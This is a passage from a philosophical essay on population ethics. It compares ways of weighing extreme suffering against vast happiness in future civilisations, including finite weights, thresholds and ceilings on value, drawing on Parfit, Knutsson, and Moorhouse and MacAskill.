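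Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that Dostoevsky would really have made the trade. But they think that minds unlike ours might have experiences far beyond anything we know. Our successors' suffering could then be much worse than ours, or their happiness much better, and *r* depends on both.

Ord's more basic objection to giving suffering extra weight is that it isn't clear what the extra weight means. One person might say that an hour of burning contains a thousand units of suffering, each as important as a unit of happiness. Another might say that it contains ten units, each a hundred times as important. They would agree about every choice. Knutsson answers that if this is a problem, it is equally a problem for traditional utilitarians, who need the same units to say that happiness and suffering count equally. We can avoid this problem here because *r* compares whole lives, however we divide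 them into units.

One critic of thresholds suggests that people tempted by them should instead choose an enormous finite weight, holding, for example, that it would take trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to outweigh one second of a cluster headache. Suppose the figure is 10<sup>24</sup> years. If flourishing lives last eighty years and are blissful throughout, Vast, with its 10<sup>28</sup> people, contains 8 × 10<sup>29</sup> years of bliss. That would outweigh 800,000 seconds of headache, or a little over nine days. The happiness in One Victim would outweigh less than a ten-billionth of a second.

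The critic says that such a weight would have the same practical implications as a threshold without the theoretical problems. It does avoid some of them, since nobody has to find the point at which happiness can no longer make up for suffering. But it brings back the problem of small risks. A one in a trillion chance of a second of headache would count for as much as a trillion years of bliss. If the weight were large enough to condemn Vast for nine days of headache, the customer in the ice cream shop would still have to choose the flavour with the lower risk, whatever it tasted like, and small risks would decide the rest of her everyday choices too.

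Defenders of a threshold use such numbers for the opposite purpose. Like believers in the curve, they think the further step to infinity is small. They compare three people's views of an hour-long cluster headache. The first thinks one flourishing month would make up for it. The second demands TREE(3) flourishing years, a finite number so large that 3^^^3 is tiny beside it. The third thinks no amount would be enough. The defenders say the second person has much more in common with the third than with the first.

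In practice that is right, but the second person, unlike the third, can lower her number if she finds the verdict about ice cream absurd, and lower it again if the next verdict is absurd too. She also has to say why she chose that number. Vast is better than Empty if *r* is 10<sup>14</sup> and worse if *r* is 10<sup>16</sup>, and I know of no evidence that could show which value is right.

### A limit on the value of happiness

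We can limit how much happiness adds, with a ceiling like Knutsson's, instead of making suffering weigh more. The table applies a simple version, in which each flourishing life adds 1 until their total value reaches the ceiling, and further flourishing lives add nothing. Each tortured life counts for −100.

| Ceiling on happiness | One Victim | Vast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | −50 | about −10<sup>15</sup> |
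| 10<sup>12</sup> | about +10<sup>12</sup> | about −10<sup>15</sup> |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | about +10<sup>12</sup> | +9 × 10<sup>15</sup> |

For any ceiling between 100 and 10<sup>15</sup>, One Victim is better than Empty, and Vast is worse than Empty. A finite weight of 10<sup>13</sup> gives the opposite result. With a ceiling, the number of victims matters even when they are extremely rare. This fits the reaction of someone who could tolerate one victim among a trillion happy people but could not tolerate ten trillion victims.

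Parfit's best-known objection is to a version that applies the limit separately to each period of history. On this version, adding people to one century brings less and less benefit, but adding another century of people brings as much as before. Parfit rejected a similar limit on suffering, because he thought it would be wrong to count a life of unbearable suffering as less bad just because many other people were alive. He then compared two futures with the same enormous number of people. In both, nearly everyone lives much better than most people do now, but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. In the first future, everyone lives in a single century, and in the second, they are spread over ten billion centuries. With a limit on benefit but not on suffering, the first future would be very bad and the second very good. Parfit called this the Absurd Conclusion.

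The same thing can happen to Vast. Suppose that the happiness of any one century can't be worth more than ten billion flourishing lives. If everyone in Vast lives in the same century, its happiness is worth 10<sup>10</sup> and its suffering −10<sup>15</sup>, so Vast is a catastrophe. If they live over ten trillion centuries, each century has 10<sup>15</sup> flourishing people and one victim, and is worth 10<sup>10</sup> − 100. The total is then about 10<sup>23</sup>, so the founders could turn a catastrophe into a triumph by having their planets inhabited in different centuries instead of all at once.

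We can avoid this by applying one ceiling to all of history. But Beard and Kaczmarek think the result is hardly less absurd, because adding more groups of people just like the existing ones could turn a very good world into a very bad one. Suppose the ceiling is 10<sup>13</sup>, and each planet is a copy of One Victim. The first ten planets bring happiness up to the ceiling. After that, each new planet adds a tortured life but no more positive value. At a hundred billion planets, the suffering cancels all the happiness, and one more planet makes the total worse than nothing.

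A defender of the ceiling could say that this isn't absurd, because there are now a hundred billion victims and the world was already so happy that more happiness would add no value. But the last planet is exactly like the first, and judging it by how many other planets there are means giving up separability again.

Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considers views on which extra good lives add less and less value, up to a limit. He finds them less implausible than a rival view he rejects, but thinks they face strong objections. Mulgan (2001), in *What's really wrong with the limited quantity view?*, argues that Parfit's original argument against a limit fails, but offers a more general objection that he thinks defeats a broad range of utilitarian views.

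### Adding up goods and bads separately

Moorhouse and MacAskill examine limits like these in their contribution to Forethought's *Better Futures* essays (August 2025). They ask how hard it would be to reach a "mostly-great" future, one at least half as good as the best that humanity could realistically achieve, on a scale where extinction counts as zero.

They begin with a limit on the value of the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can observe and very likely contains many other civilisations, so ours would make only a tiny difference to the total. Over so small a difference, value would rise with happiness in nearly a straight line, just as a short stretch of a huge circle looks straight. Each flourishing life we added would therefore be worth practically as much as the one before.

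This doesn't bring us back to total utilitarianism if the badness of suffering has no limit. When distant happiness has taken the universe close to the ceiling, an extra flourishing life adds very little, but an extra tortured life is as bad as ever. Suppose a flourishing life adds only a trillionth of what it otherwise would. If it otherwise took a hundred flourishing lives to make up for one tortured life, it would now take 10<sup>14</sup>. One Victim would be worse than Empty and Vast would be better, as with a finite weight on suffering.

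A limit behaves differently if it applies only to the difference our civilisation makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill also ask whether we should add up goods and bads separately or jointly. If we add them separately, we apply one limit to the total of the goods and, if bads have a limit too, another to the total of the bads, then combine the results. If we add them jointly, we subtract the bads from the goods and apply the limit to what is left.

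Forethought considers the separate method more natural, but thinks it makes the value of a future extremely sensitive to small amounts of suffering. This method puts one limit on the value of happiness and another on the disvalue of suffering. Forethought imagines a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives in our solar system. Suppose that this takes us halfway to the limit for happiness, and that the limit for suffering is the same size. Civilisation then spreads to all 10<sup>22</sup> stars within its reach and uses one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources for bads instead of goods. The bads add up to a whole star system's worth, enough to take us halfway to the limit for suffering. Even if the goods have almost reached their own limit, the future has less than half of the greatest possible value.

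The future in the example is still much better than Empty. The example shows how a tiny proportion of suffering could make a future fall well short of the best one, which is a weaker objection than saying the future is worse than nothing. The stronger objection requires that suffering can count for more than happiness ever could. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that plausible, because it seems that any dystopia could be made twice as bad by making it much bigger. If each star system of misery takes away half of the greatest possible value, two are enough to outweigh any amount of happiness.

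We can test Vast in the same way. Over a hundred generations, common-sense utopia would contain 10<sup>13</sup> people, which is also the number of victims in Vast. Suppose that the value of happiness has an upper limit, that those 10<sup>13</sup> happy lives reach half of it, that a tortured life is a hundred times as bad as one of them is good, and that the badness of suffering has no limit. The suffering in Vast then subtracts fifty times the most value that happiness could provide. The suffering in One Victim subtracts less than a hundred-billionth of that maximum, so that future remains good.

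If we add up goods and bads jointly, Vast is nearly perfect, because its happiness exceeds its suffering by an enormous margin. But Moorhouse and MacAskill find that the joint method also has a strange result. On this method, a future with a million galaxies of misery and just enough galaxies of happiness to balance them is no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it mostly great. They think a change that small shouldn't make so much difference.

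They also reject any meaningful limit on how bad suffering can be. If goods and bads count separately and the badness of suffering has nearly reached its limit, adding any amount of further suffering along with a little happiness could be an improvement. Someone who wants to limit the value of happiness therefore has good reason to leave the badness of suffering unlimited, and that combination condemns Vast.

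Someone who is unsure whether value has these limits may find that the view with no limit on the badness of suffering determines her decisions. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three views on which the best feasible future has a value of 1 and extinction has a value of 0. On two of them, the worst feasible future has a value of −1, but on the third, which limits the value of happiness and not the badness of suffering, it has a value of −10,000. Suppose a plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 10 per cent chance of the worst and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. Its expected value is 0.6 on two of the views and −999.3 on the third. The average is about −333, so someone who gave each view equal weight would prefer extinction. This result assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill also discuss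 another way of comparing the views, on which a similar plan comes out better than a much safer one, and they don't claim to know which comparison is right.

None of the readers who put questions to Moorhouse in a *Better Futures Discussion Thread* in April 2026 took up the argument about separate totals, though one objected that the series assumes the future will be good by default. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill had left out futures worse than extinction to keep their argument focused, not because they thought such futures were very unlikely or not worth attention. He also warned against thinking of a future that falls far short of the best as barren, since all the joy in it would be real. Someone who counts suffering without a limit could reply that any agony in it would be real too.

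### Victims whom the founders could have spared

Suppose the founders of One Victim could have had Clean instead if they had checked the design of its minds once more. A total utilitarian would regret only a tiny loss of well-being, but many people would say the founders had also wronged the victim. Like the objection to complicity in Omelas, this objection is to what somebody did, and it doesn't get weaker as the happy population grows.

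Parfit shows why it can be difficult to say that we wrong people by creating them. He describes Ruth, who conceives a child knowing there is an even chance that he will inherit a disease that will kill him at about forty. If she had chosen differently, that child would never have existed, and forty years of life can be well worth having. Parfit concludes that the objection to choices like hers can't rest only on the rights of the people affected. We also have to compare their lives with the lives other people would have had instead.

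A tortured being has a simpler complaint, because its life isn't worth living. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that, in Parfit's late work, existing can be good for someone even though it isn't better for them than never being born. If that is right, existing can also be bad for someone. The founders gave the victim a terrible life, and we can see what is wrong with that without imagining a luckier being in its place.

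How much this forbids depends on how far the founders must go to avoid having victims. Knutsson endorses a theory of obligation by Clark Wolf that "forbids the purchase of bliss for some at the price of misery for others". He also thinks that the risks people face and their inability to consent to existing count against creating them, and he accepts that this makes having children wrong. Most people don't think having children is wrong, so they need a less demanding rule. They might require the founders to take every precaution that isn't too burdensome.

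But then they have to say how much flourishing is too much to give up. Suppose a safeguard would prevent all the torture in either civilisation but reduce the flourishing population by a tenth. In One Victim, sparing one victim would mean 10<sup>11</sup> fewer flourishing lives. In Vast, sparing ten trillion victims would mean 10<sup>27</sup> fewer, or 10<sup>14</sup> for each victim. If the founders may refuse the safeguard because the loss is too great, we are weighing happiness against torture again and need something like *r*. If no loss is too great, the founders should found nothing, since that always avoids having victims.

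As with package deals, the people who would bear that loss would never exist, so they could not object to it. But the stricter answer rules out more futures than a threshold does, because a single barely bad life would be enough to forbid an otherwise flourishing civilisation.

Even the moderate rule, which requires only reasonable precautions, forbids things that a threshold allows. Suppose a trillion flourishing beings create a servant for their own convenience, and its boredom makes its life slightly worse than no life at all. On a threshold view, their happiness makes up for its boredom, but they have still wronged it. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention the possibility that it is wrong to own a digital being with moral status even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, a civilisation could wrong billions of its members without any of them suffering.

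The rule and the threshold can also conflict. Suppose the only way to prevent two beings from being tortured is to create a third and torture it instead. A consequentialist whose first priority is to minimize the number of tortured lives should do it. Someone who thinks we mustn't wrong the beings we create will probably refuse.

In other cases, only the threshold gives a reason to object. The founders of Vast might have done everything anyone could reasonably ask and still have ended up with ten trillion victims. Some members of a civilisation might also choose, with full knowledge, to live in agony for an art or a religion, and the others might respect their choice. It is hard to say who would have wronged them, but if their lives lay beyond the threshold, the civilisation would be worse than Empty. And if astronomers discovered that Vast had evolved without founders in another galaxy,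 someone who objected only to wrongdoing might find nothing in its origins to object to, but a believer in a threshold would have to wish it had never begun.
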